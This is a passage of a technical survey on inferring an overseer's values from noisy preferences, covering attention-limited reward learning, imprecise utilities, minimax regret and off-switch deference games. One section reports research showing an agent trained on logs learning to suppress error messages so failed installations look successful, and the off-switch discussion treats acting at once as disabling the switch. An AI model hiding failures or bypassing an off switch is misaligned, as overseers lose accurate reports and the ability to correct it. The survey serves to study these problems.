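Cautious scoring uses the value that only 1% of the distribution falls below. Without cautious scoring, the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one. The 2023 experiment used jailbreaks from that period and did not train a chatbot. The researchers also created the hidden context themselves by mixing two sets of instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method would find mixed feelings within one person.

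A distribution for each response also can't show which state of mind the overseer is in now. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, learn more by keeping each person's answers together. Their model infers a hidden variable from several of a person's answers and uses it to predict that person's rewards. On language tasks it did 10 to 25% better than earlier approaches, including the distributional one. They studied differences between people, but a developer who recorded the date of each answer could try grouping one overseer's answers by day in the same way.

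### A small gap or an unnoticed one

Inattention can mislead a Bradley-Terry fit even when the overseer's values never change. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of choosing one response over another as

η + β × (true difference in reward)

Here β is the attention this comparison gets, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the longer or more confident response. A 50–50 split may mean that the two responses are equally good. It may also mean that one is much better but the difference is hard to see, as when fluent medical advice contains a subtle error. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". Xing also proves that choice probabilities alone can't in general separate reward, attention and defaults.

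Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. Suppose replies A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0, and only the difference between B and C is easy to notice. If the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C, A wins 52.5% of each of its comparisons, while B beats C 62% of the time. Most judgements favour the better reply in every pair, but Bradley-Terry ranks B first because its average chance of winning is 55%, higher than A's 52.5%.

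This kind of distortion can be detected because it makes the three results inconsistent with the Bradley-Terry model. The other two comparisons imply log-odds of 0.6 for A over C, not 0.1. Xing found larger mismatches than chance would produce in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. These mismatches rule out a single score per chatbot, but they don't prove that attention is the cause, because voters with different tastes could produce the same effect.

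Response times may help estimate the gap between two options. In a dataset of visual judgements, Xing found that response times carried information about the size of this gap that single choices did not. However, they did not improve Kaufmann and colleagues' chatbot reward model.

### Separating error from value spread

Elicitation error and value spread are even harder to tell apart when each question comes up only once. Suppose the felt gap between A and B has an average d, a variance V from changes in what the overseer cares about, and a variance E from errors. If all of these are normal and independent, then

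P(A over B) = Φ( d / √(V + E) )

The data depend only on the sum V + E, so an overseer with V = 3 and E = 1 gives the same data as one with V = 1 and E = 3. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people like to see the label for a point, pools even more, using one normal distribution for both differences between participants and changes within each participant. That is enough to rank label positions, but not to show whether any participant was torn between them.

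Separating V from E takes a nested design, in which the same person answers the same question several times within a session, again in other sessions, and in more than one wording. Suppose the overseer picks A and B equally often overall, and that momentary error contributes 1 to the variance of the felt gap, differences between sessions contribute 2, and differences between wordings contribute 1. The chance that two of her answers match is then ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the fraction of the total variance of 4 that the two answers share.

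| The two answers come from | Shared variance | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Same session, same wording | 3 of 4 | 77% |
| Same session, different wording | 2 of 4 | 67% |
| Different sessions, same wording | 1 of 4 | 58% |
| Different sessions, different wording | 0 of 4 | 50% |

If all the variance were momentary error, every row would be 50%. Single answers would split evenly in both cases and show no difference.

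Repeating a question within a session gives an estimate of the overseer's momentary error, provided she doesn't remember her previous answer. If she does and wants to be consistent, her answers will match too often, and the estimate will be too low. If her priorities shift within minutes, the estimate will include that variation in her values as error.

Repeating comparisons across sessions measures value spread together with anything else that changes from day to day, such as tiredness, mood and lasting changes of mind. Including related pairs in each session, as in the test for a mixture of utility functions, would help separate value spread from tiredness, because tiredness is unlikely to make an overseer favour candour on every pair.

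Researchers can estimate the effect of phrasing by varying a question's wording, as long as the versions mean the same thing. If one version says "ready to send" and another says "good", the overseer may be answering two different questions.

The design gives the variances only as multiples of the momentary error, so it still doesn't supply the missing unit. It also needs many answers, since even 100 pairs in each row would leave each percentage uncertain by eight to ten points either way. A developer would probably have to combine many questions or many people and assume that the variances are similar across them. The larger of the two ten-session kidney experiments already used part of this design, repeating its questions both within and across sessions, though it didn't compare wordings.

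### When the model of the overseer is wrong

Repeated questions can't reveal an error that the overseer makes every time, so the developer has to build that error into the model of how she answers, and the model will never be exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much errors in such a model affect the inferred reward when a system learns by watching someone act. The same question applies when a system learns from comparisons.

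In the worst case, a small error in the assumed model of a person's behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions can vary continuously, it is possible to construct, for any dataset and any assumed model, a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. This is unlikely to occur by accident, because the person's behaviour has to differ from the model's predictions at precisely the actions that are in the dataset.

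They also prove a reassuring result for smoother cases:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

This bound requires the log-probability of each action, for both the person and the model, to curve downwards with a curvature of at least c as the reward parameters change. If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04.

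Bradley-Terry meets the condition as long as rewards are bounded, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the allowed reward gap between two replies grows. The curvature is 0.25 at a gap of zero and less than 0.007 at a gap of five, so allowing gaps that large makes the bound about 38 times looser. Adding a fixed chance of random answers, as "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) does, violates the condition.

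Their experiments were encouraging. In grid mazes and a moon-landing game, they simulated people who were short-sighted or misjudged how the world worked, and small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also collected landings from ten real people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the assumed model became more like these players, the inferred reward improved. However, the "true" human in this test was a program trained to imitate all ten players. The theory also assumes that the data identify a unique reward.

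### Overseers who misread what happened

One consistent error is a false belief about what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models someone who sees only a log of an AI agent's work. To compare logs, she imagines what could have produced each one and compares the average value of those possibilities. Ordinary reward learning then trains the agent to produce logs that look good to her.

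In one example, an agent installs two pieces of software and the second installation fails. If the log shows the error, the overseer values the result at −4. If the agent uses a command that hides error messages, she sees only the successful installation and values the result at +1. Unless she is suspicious enough of missing messages, the agent learns during training to hide its failures.

Lang and colleagues prove that this is one of two general patterns. Suppose that what she sees depends only on what happened, that the agent's behaviour looks best to her but isn't, and that the best behaviour doesn't look best to her. Compared with the best behaviour, the agent's must then show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification* or both. Deceptive inflation makes her overestimate the results more, so the behaviour looks better to her. Overjustification makes her underestimate the results less,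 but it also makes the results worse. For example, an agent might fill the log with detail that she dislikes, because she would otherwise doubt that it had done the work.

Knowing the overseer's beliefs helps identify her preferences, but it may not be enough. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, and she considers the two cases equally likely. We can then infer only their average value from her choices. If the average is 5, both cases might be worth 5, or hiding errors might be worth 100 and not hiding them −90. An agent trained on the second pair of values would always hide errors.

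In four small tests with simulated overseers, a learner that knew the overseer's beliefs found the best behaviour three times, while an ordinary learner never did. The theory did not guarantee one of those three successes, and Lang and colleagues attribute it to luck. They also prove that if the choices leave no ambiguity about the overseer's values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

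Nobody could list an overseer's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe her beliefs in terms of features she cares about, such as whether a program works. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs vary enough between observations to separate the features. If she always believes that tidy code works, a developer can't tell from her choices which of the two she values. The developer only needs a set of features rich enough to express hers, and Lang and Forré suggest building one from a large AI model, though they haven't tested this.

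### What decisions under uncertainty reveal

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that uncertainty about the facts can make a decision-maker's values easier to learn. In its example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The doctor minimizes expected loss by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If the doctor treats at 30% but not at 20%, c must lie between 0.2 and 0.3. If every case were obvious, doctors would make the same decisions whatever their value of c, so c couldn't be identified from those decisions.

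The number of decisions needed to estimate c to within ε, with a chance of error of at most δ, is

log(2/δ) / (p ε)

where p measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, estimating c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 74 decisions. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, it takes about 740. The same formula applies to a doctor who ignores some of the evidence, provided the learner knows which evidence. If it doesn't, c can still be learned under further conditions, but the number of decisions grows roughly with 1/ε² as ε shrinks.

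The result assumes that the learner knows the probability of a heart attack in each case, and that the doctor minimizes expected loss, which people often fail to do. It also assumes one fixed threshold. No single value of c fits a doctor who treats one patient at 30% risk and sends another home at 40%, so the learner must again determine whether the inconsistency reflects a mistake or a change in values.

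Risky choices can also reveal some of what plain comparisons leave out. In the earlier example, A was worth either 10 or 5 to the overseer on candour days, B was worth 4 and C was worth 0. Suppose she can choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise. If A is worth 10, she should accept the gamble once the probability of A reaches 40%. If A is worth 5, the probability should have to reach 80%. Her choices can therefore distinguish the two cases, which plain comparisons could not. Gambles on kindness days would likewise show how far apart the replies are on those days. They wouldn't show how much a unit of utility on a kindness day is worth on a candour day, and without knowing that, no average over her days has a definite value.

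## Sets of utilities in place of one distribution

If nobody knows how to convert units of utility between candour days and kindness days, a developer can keep both utility functions rather than average them. *Imprecise probability* is the study of how to make decisions with a set of probability distributions or utility functions instead of a single one.

There are two reasons to leave out the probabilities. First, the learner may have no evidence for them. For example, two answers from a new overseer give it no good grounds for putting the chance that she cares most about candour at 50% instead of 20%. Second, if she has never settled how to weigh candour against kindness, "a 60% chance that candour matters more to her" doesn't describe any fact about her. More answers would solve the first problem but not the second.

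Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, similarly distinguish incomparability in the preferences themselves from gaps in what a learner knows about them. Suppose a learner knows only that someone prefers an option scoring (0, 0, 2) on three criteria to one scoring (0, 4, 0). If equal scores on a criterion never affect her choice, she must also prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0). The learner cannot infer her preference between (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2), so a cautious method leaves that pair unranked.

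They also argue that people's preferences really are incomplete, if a preference must stay the same over a reasonable time and when the question changes in irrelevant ways. In one of their examples, people choose between cleaning up a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year and partially for $250,000. When psychologists asked 104 people to choose, 48% picked the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% gave figures that favoured the complete one. This is good evidence against one stable ranking, but it doesn't show that people hold a definite set of utilities, because the same result could occur if people formed their preferences while answering or found the question confusing.

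### Preference as unanimity

With a set of utilities U, the usual rule is unanimity:

A is at least as good as B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U

If some functions in U rank A higher and others rank B higher, A and B are incomparable. If U has only one function, this can't happen, and the rule reduces to ordinary utility.

Economists arrived at this rule by dropping standard utility theory's assumption of *completeness*, which says that a person can rank any two options or call them equal. The theory also assumes that preferences are transitive, that they don't jump when probabilities change slightly, and that mixing the same third option into both choices doesn't change which one is preferred. For example, someone who prefers A to B must also prefer an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C. Together these assumptions give a single utility function. Robert Aumann studied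 utility theory without completeness in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok later derived the version with a set of utility functions.

Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, classifies these results by the kind of imprecision they allow. In Aumann's and Dubra's versions, the probabilities of events are known and only the utilities form a set. Other theories fix the utilities and use a set of probabilities, and the most general ones allow sets of both. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, treat complete beliefs with incomplete values, and incomplete beliefs with complete values, as special cases of one theory.

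The two kinds of imprecision need different remedies. An overseer who doesn't know whether the magazine would reject the story can ask its editor, but the editor can't tell her how to weigh candour against kindness.

Nau's approach also gives a way to measure a range of utilities. The best possible reply has a utility of 1 and the worst has 0. Suppose the overseer prefers reply A to a gamble with a 40% chance of the best reply and a 60% chance of the worst. She would give up A if the chance of the best reply were 70%, and she has no preference when it is between 40% and 70%. Each utility function in her set then gives A a utility between 0.4 and 0.7.

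### Choosing when the utilities disagree

Unanimity often leaves several options unranked, so a system needs another rule to choose among them. Suppose the overseer has two utilities, one for candour and one for kindness, and the system can give one of three replies to the short-story question. A is blunt, B is warm, and D is balanced, naming two faults gently. A reply's *regret* under a utility is how far it falls short of the best reply under that utility.

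| | Candour | Kindness | Worst case | Largest regret | 50–50 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| B (warm) | 4 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 5.5 |
| D (balanced) | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 |

- *Maximality* rejects a reply only if some other reply is better under every utility. It keeps all three.
- *E-admissibility* keeps a reply only if it is best under at least one utility in the set. It keeps A and B.
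- The *worst-case* rule picks the reply whose lowest utility is highest, which is B.
- *Minimax regret* picks the reply whose largest regret is smallest, which is D.
- A 50–50 distribution over the two utilities picks A, which has the highest average.

The last three rules give three different replies. Minimax regret gives D, the reply that E-admissibility rules out because it isn't best under either utility or any weighted average of the two. Choosing at random between A (55% of the time) and B (45%) also does better than D on average, scoring 8.4 for candour and 3.15 for kindness.

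Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, applies the same argument to beliefs. His example has six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Maximality keeps four of the bets, and E-admissibility keeps three. The worst-case rule picks a bet that pays 2.35 however the coin lands, although no probability in the range makes it the best bet. Choosing at random between two of the other bets, with the right odds, gives an expected payoff of 2.4 however the coin lands. Troffaes takes this as a reason to prefer E-admissibility to maximality. The two rules agree when there are only two options or when random mixtures count as options.

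Both rules also have the convenient property that removing distributions from the set never adds options to the list. The worst-case rule usually gives a single answer even in complete ignorance. This is useful for a machine that has to act, but the answer doesn't show how little information the machine has. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives axioms that characterize maximality and E-admissibility exactly, so a developer can compare the two by their assumptions as well as by their results in examples.

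The lack of a common unit is a problem here too. Multiplying every number in the kindness column by three doesn't change how the overseer ranks the replies under each utility, but it changes the worst-case choice from B to D, the minimax-regret choice from D to B, and the 50–50 choice from A to B. Maximality and E-admissibility give the same lists as before. They are less decisive, but they don't depend on how a point of candour compares with a point of kindness.

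### Two reasons for "I can't choose"

Benavoli and colleagues distinguish a person who can't notice a difference between two options because her single utility function gives them nearly equal values from one who notices the differences but finds that some favour one option and some the other. The kidney study that let people flip a coin found signs of both.

Asking about each consideration separately would help distinguish the two cases. An overseer torn between A and B can immediately say which is more candid and which is kinder. An overseer who can't notice a difference between them would struggle with those questions too.

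If the developer forces her to choose, both situations look like noise. The single-utility Gaussian-process model already allows for guesses between options that are too close to tell apart. When two utilities conflict, she might combine them with a weight w on candour and 1 − w on kindness, and the weight might vary from one answer to the next. Let g₁ and g₂ be A's advantages over B in candour and kindness. If w has a mean of t and a small standard deviation of τ, then

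P(A over B) ≈ Φ( (t g₁ + (1 − t) g₂) / (τ |g₁ − g₂|) )

In the table, g₁ is 8 and g₂ is −7. With t at 0.5 and τ at 0.1, the average gap is 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.5, and she picks A 63% of the time. If A were instead better by 0.5 on both utilities, the average gap would still be 0.5, but she would always pick A because changes in the weight wouldn't affect the gap. A model with the same noise for every pair can't produce both results.

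A consistent person can look unreliable because the form offered only two answers. This also affects whether an assistant should defer to her.

### Adding a fourth answer

One remedy is to let people answer that two options are incomparable. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, allow this answer as well as the first option being better, the second being better, or the two being equal. They cite Aumann's argument that forcing a person to decide violates rationality, and that being unable to decide does not.

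Their model extends Bradley-Terry by giving each answer a score and making its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. With two utilities, the scores are

A is better: (g₁ + g₂) / 2

B is better: −(g₁ + g₂) / 2

equal: α

incomparable: γ |g₁ − g₂| / √2 + β

Here α and β describe how readily she gives the last two answers, and γ describes how sensitive she is to conflict. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model predicts "incomparable" 98% of the time for gaps of 8 and −7, but only 17% of the time for gaps of 0.5 and 0.5, which have the same total. Ordinary Bradley-Terry, applied to the total, would give 73% for A in both cases.

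Drago and colleagues prove that unlimited answers of this kind, given varied enough comparisons, identify the sum of the utilities. With two utilities, the answers also identify the conflict between them, except for its scale and which utility is which. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of utilities fit the answers equally well. Fitting is also harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model meeting their conditions on how the four answers should behave has a convex loss, so a standard optimizer can get stuck on a poor fit.

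The results are mainly theoretical, with a small grid-world illustration. They assume that an answer of "incomparable" always signals a conflict between objectives. People could also give that answer because the question is unclear or they know too little, and the model would count both cases as conflict.

### Learning several utilities from choice sets

A developer can also show the overseer several options at once and let her keep as many as she likes. If she keeps A and B and rejects C, then A and B are incomparable to her, and at least one of them beats C on every utility. She doesn't have to say which one. *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings* (Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier, 2020) trained neural networks on choices like these. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) gave each hidden utility its own Gaussian process and predicted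 choices more accurately on ten simulated benchmarks.

When there are two options and two utilities, their model gives the chance that she keeps both as

1 − Φ(g₁/σ) Φ(g₂/σ) − Φ(−g₁/σ) Φ(−g₂/σ)

Each product is the chance that one option beats the other on both utilities. If σ is 1, the chance of keeping both options is 73% when the gaps are 1 and −1, and 27% when both gaps are 1. Larger choice sets are harder to learn from because more options could have beaten each rejected one.

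The method can also learn the number of utilities. It fits the model with one utility, then two, and so on, and keeps the number that best predicts choices left out of the fit. In a simulation with two true utilities and 50 choice sets of three options, the prediction score was −882 with one utility, −34 with two and −42 with three (higher is better). Benavoli and Azzimonti add that the model works well as long as it has at least as many utilities as the person has criteria, so guessing slightly too many is safer than guessing too few.

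Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga also used five engineering datasets, treating three measured properties of each item as the three utilities. On a 3D-printing dataset, their model reached 90% accuracy. An ordinary single-utility Gaussian process reached 84% when a majority of the three properties settled each conflict, and 74% when a coin flip did. On one of the five datasets, the single-utility model with the majority rule did slightly better than theirs. Nobody can predict a coin flip, so that comparison is harsh. A program generated all the choices by applying the model's own rule to the measured properties, so these tests don't show that people choose this way.

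The method also learns too little for some decision rules. In the noise-free version, choice sets reveal only how each utility orders the options. Replacing the kindness scores of 0, 3 and 7 with 0, 1 and 100 would leave every choice the same. These orderings are enough for maximality, but not for the worst-case rule or minimax regret.

### Minimax regret when decisions come in sequence

To calculate regret, a system needs bounds on the rewards. Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), applied this approach to sequences of decisions, modelled as Markov decision processes. A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. They assume that everything except the reward is known. The user gives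 only an upper and a lower bound for each reward, and R is the set of all reward functions within those bounds.

Let f list how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value under a reward function r is then r · f, the sum of each reward multiplied by its frequency. The method chooses f by

regret of f under r = (best value any policy achieves under r) − r · f

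maximum regret of f = largest regret of f under any r in R

minimax regret = smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves

If the minimax regret is 3, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than 3, whichever reward function in R is the true one.

R contains infinitely many reward functions, so the method alternates between two smaller problems. It finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions, then searches all of R for the one that makes this policy look worst. It adds that function to the list and repeats until the search finds nothing worse. The search needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, so exact solutions are practical only for small problems. An approximation was much faster, with an average error well under 10%.

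To narrow the bounds, the system asks whether a reward is at least the midpoint of its current range. Suppose there are two actions, where the first has a reward between 2 and 10 and the second has a reward between 4 and 6. The worst-case rule picks the second action, because 4 is more than 2. Minimax regret picks the first, because its largest regret is 6 − 2 = 4, compared with 10 − 4 = 6 for the second. If the user says the first action's reward is at least 6, that action's largest regret falls to zero. The system can then stop, even though the reward could still be anywhere from 6 to 10.

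In larger problems, the system has to decide which reward to ask about. It multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often the corresponding action occurs in either the current policy or the rival policy that makes the current one look worst, then asks about the reward with the highest product. Robots can instead choose questions by information gain, as *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) notes, but they may then ask about rewards that would never change the decision.

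Regan and Boutilier tested their method on 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. On average, maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions, and the policy was close to the best possible after fewer than 50. The total width of the ranges was still 67.8% of its starting value. A simpler strategy that always asked about the widest range cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

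They also tried a problem with 900 combinations of state and action, in which a system divides computing resources between two servers. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, and the system had asked about only 12% of the combinations. When it used the worst-case rule instead of minimax regret, it asked about 68% of them and learned worse policies.

These results suggest that a system can act well while most of the person's reward function remains unknown. But in the experiments, a program answered every question correctly from a fixed reward function. A real overseer who wrongly said that a reward was at least 6 would permanently exclude the true value. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. The method also assumes that the overseer can answer questions about exact amounts, although Regan and Boutilier note that choices between gambles could replace these questions.

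### Objections to using sets

Critics say that the bounds of a set are as arbitrary as a prior. In Troffaes's example, lowering the upper bound on the chance of heads from 70% to 65% makes one bet no longer E-admissible, and raising the lower bound from 28% to 36% changes which bet the worst-case rule picks. A defender can reply that people can give bounds by answering simple yes-or-no questions, and that a slightly wrong bound often only adds or removes one candidate. This reply works for maximality and E-admissibility, but much less well for rules that pick a single option.

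Asking people directly for the edges of their range also makes it hard to reward honest answers. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) studied forecasters who believe, for example, that the chance of rain is between 60% and 80%. They found that a payment scheme can't reward honest reporting of the range unless the decision-maker tells the forecaster something about how they will use it. To prevent manipulation, the decision-maker should reveal only the probabilities of using various rules for acting on the range. This works because the decision-maker eventually sees whether it rains, whereas no later event shows whether an overseer reported her range of values honestly.

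Under the worst-case rule, one extreme utility can determine the choice. Suppose we add a far-fetched third utility to the table, which gives A −98, B −100 and D −99. The worst-case choice changes from B to A because of a two-point difference, even though A is worth nothing in kindness. Minimax regret still picks D, because all three replies are almost equally bad under the new utility and so none causes much regret under it. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret partly for this reason. But an implausible utility can also determine the minimax regret choice. If the third utility instead gave A 100 and the others 0, minimax regret would pick A. Since the set has no probabilities, the only protection is to decide which utilities to leave out.

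Incomplete preferences may also stop a system from acting. Benavoli and colleagues accept that their assistant stays undecided and takes no action when the available actions are incomparable. Doing nothing can be harmful, so a developer has to treat it as another option with its own utilities. Benavoli and colleagues also cite evidence that people often choose in two stages, first removing the clearly worse options and then using a secondary criterion or chance to pick from the rest. A system could do the same, and could ask the overseer when the stakes are high.

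The system could also accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose it starts with a slightly improved A, worth 13 for candour and 1 for kindness. It may swap this for B, and then swap B for the original A. Both swaps are permissible because B is incomparable to either version of A, but the system ends up one point worse off on both utilities. One reply is that incomplete preferences allow these swaps without requiring them. Another response is to add a rule against accepting anything worse than an option the system has already given up. This prevents the loss, but the system then has to keep a record of its past choices, and two systems with the same values and options could act differently because of their histories.

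Sets can also fail to shrink as data arrives. Suppose an overseer picks A in 70 of 100 repeats and the learner wants to estimate her long-run rate. If it starts with every prior that counts for two earlier answers, however they are split, its estimates will range from 70/102 to 72/102, or about 69% to 71%. If it also allows priors that count for a million or a billion earlier answers, some of them will barely move, and the range will stay close to 0 to 100%. Limiting the strength of the priors solves the problem, but the limit is another arbitrary choice. But when the set represents the overseer's own unsettled values, it shouldn't shrink just because she has answered more questions.

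Many Bayesians would say that a *hierarchical prior* serves the same purpose without these problems. If the learner doesn't know the probability p that the candour utility applies on a given day, it can put a distribution on p as well. If every value of p is equally likely, the average is 50%, so in the three-reply table the learner picks A, just as it would with a fixed 50–50 distribution. But if the candour utility applies on only two of the first ten days, the average falls to 25% and the learner switches to B, whereas a fixed 50–50 distribution would never change.

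Averaging is a strong answer when the uncertainty is the learner's. It gives a definite choice, becomes more precise with data and rules out the losing trades. It works less well if the overseer herself has no settled trade-off between candour and kindness, because it still needs a common unit for the two and ranks every pair of replies, even pairs she repeatedly and carefully declines to rank.

The model by Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga combines the two approaches. Its Gaussian processes represent the learner's uncertainty about each utility function, while the use of several functions allows the overseer's own preferences to remain incomplete.

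## Proofs about when an uncertain assistant defers to a person

An assistant that represents its uncertainty about the overseer's values can use that uncertainty to decide whether to act alone or let her decide. Suppose it could send her short story to a magazine without asking her. The assistant doesn't know U, which is how much better sending the story would be, by her values, than not sending it.

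### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as a game between a person and a robot whose only goal is to maximize the person's utility. The robot moves first and can act at once, which gives the person utility U, or switch itself off, which gives 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead, for U, or switch it off, for 0. Acting at once represents disabling the off switch, because the person gets no chance to use it.

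Suppose the assistant believes there is a 90% chance that sending the story is worth 1 and a 10% chance that it is worth −5. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. If the overseer knows U and never makes a mistake, waiting is worth 0.9, because she blocks the bad case. If she makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.72 − 0.1 = 0.62, which is still better than acting. But if she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 0.2, which is worse than acting, because her veto is useful to the assistant only if it depends on U.

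Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is rational. They give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

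*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues object that the analysis unrealistically assumes an irrational person minimizes utility, and that the robot never learns from the person's preferences.

### Learning before deciding

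*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the learning step. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends the other a message. Here the overseer knows her utility function, and her message is a list of noisy preferences between pairs of options. The assistant fits a Gaussian process to the list, then compares a new option with the status quo and chooses whether to act, do nothing or defer. If it defers, she compares the two options herself, with fresh noise in her judgement. Both players know the prior and the amount of noise.

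Suppose the gain from acting, U, is normal with mean m and variance s², and the noise in the overseer's choice has variance a² (2σ² in the earlier notation). The assistant's decision then depends only on m, s and a. The overseer lets the assistant act if U plus the noise is above zero, which has probability Φ(U/a) for a given U. The expected gain from deferring is therefore the average of U Φ(U/a) over U.

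For a normal U and a smooth function f, a standard identity gives

average of U f(U) = m × (average of f(U)) + s² × (average slope of f at U)

U plus the noise is normal with mean m and variance t² = a² + s², so the average of Φ(U/a) is Φ(m/t). Its average slope is φ(m/t)/t, where φ is the standard normal density. This gives

value of deferring = m Φ(m/t) + (s²/t) φ(m/t)

Acting is worth m, and doing nothing is worth 0.

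Take m = 0.5 and a² = 0.5. If s = 1, then t is 1.22 and deferring is worth 0.329 + 0.300 = 0.629, so the assistant should defer. If s = 0.2, then t is 0.73 and deferring is worth 0.376 + 0.017 = 0.393, so the assistant should act. The assistant should switch from acting to deferring when s rises above about 0.64.

| | s = 1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
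| Defer to an overseer with a² = 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Defer to an overseer who makes no errors | 0.70 | 0.5004 | 0.50 |

When s is zero, the second term of the formula disappears and deferring is worth m Φ(m/a). This is less than m for any positive m, because Φ is always below 1. The assistant already knows that acting is good, so the only effect an error-prone overseer can have is to block a good action by mistake, which she does 24% of the time in this example.

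Subtracting m from the value of deferring shows what the assistant is weighing when m is positive:

advantage of deferring over acting = (s²/t) φ(m/t) − m Φ(−m/t)

The left term is the benefit gained because her veto depends on U. The right term is the loss her vetoes would cause if they were unrelated to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived this decomposition for any person whose chance of allowing the action varies smoothly with U.

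Exaggerating s, the robot's uncertainty, to make the robot safer also reduces the value it produces. In the simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait, and it reduced value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Rational and boundedly rational overseers

Benavoli and colleagues call the overseer *rational* if her choices contain no noise and *boundedly rational* if they do. They say that the assistant has no uncertainty if its prior puts all the probability on one utility function. Their main result covers the four combinations:

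| | Assistant has no uncertainty | Assistant is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational overseer | Deferring equals the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Boundedly rational overseer | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its value is at least that of acting and of doing nothing |

The bottom-left result does not hold when the options have exactly equal value, because all three actions then tie. With an error-prone overseer, uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference but not sufficient, as the case with s = 0.2 shows.

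Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers should not build assistants on point estimates. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, an assistant with a point estimate never deferred, as the theorem guarantees. Assistants with a posterior did defer, and exact and approximate posteriors gave similar results.

A second version replaces random noise with the "no noticeable difference" threshold described earlier. When the overseer can't tell the options apart, deferring has two possible payoffs, one for each option, and each includes a small penalty for indecision. An assistant that knows her utility function should not defer if the difference in utility between the options is within the threshold. If the difference is larger, deferring is as good as any alternative. An uncertain assistant needs a rule for comparing a pair of payoffs with an alternative's single payoff. A strict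 rule allows deference only if the lower payoff matches the best alternative, while a lenient rule requires only that the higher one does.

The overseer also has no reason to lie about her preferences, because the assistant uses them only to serve her. Benavoli and colleagues leave the proof for repeated games with random noise to future work.

### A forced choice between incomparable options

Benavoli and colleagues prove that a fully rational overseer appears boundedly rational to the assistant if she must choose between incomparable options and the weight she gives each utility varies between answers. An assistant with no uncertainty will therefore never defer to her.

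In the earlier candour and kindness example, reply A was better than B by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the overseer picked A 63% of the time. Relative to sending B, sending A is then worth 0.5 and letting her choose is worth 0.63 × 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

That calculation counts every choice of B as a mistake. Suppose instead that the weight she applies on a given day reflects what she values that day. Then she always chooses correctly, and the gain from A is itself normal with m = 0.5 and s = 1.5. With a = 0, the deferral formula gives 0.88, so the assistant should let her choose. The same answers lead to opposite decisions, depending on whether the assistant treats her wavering as elicitation error or as value spread.

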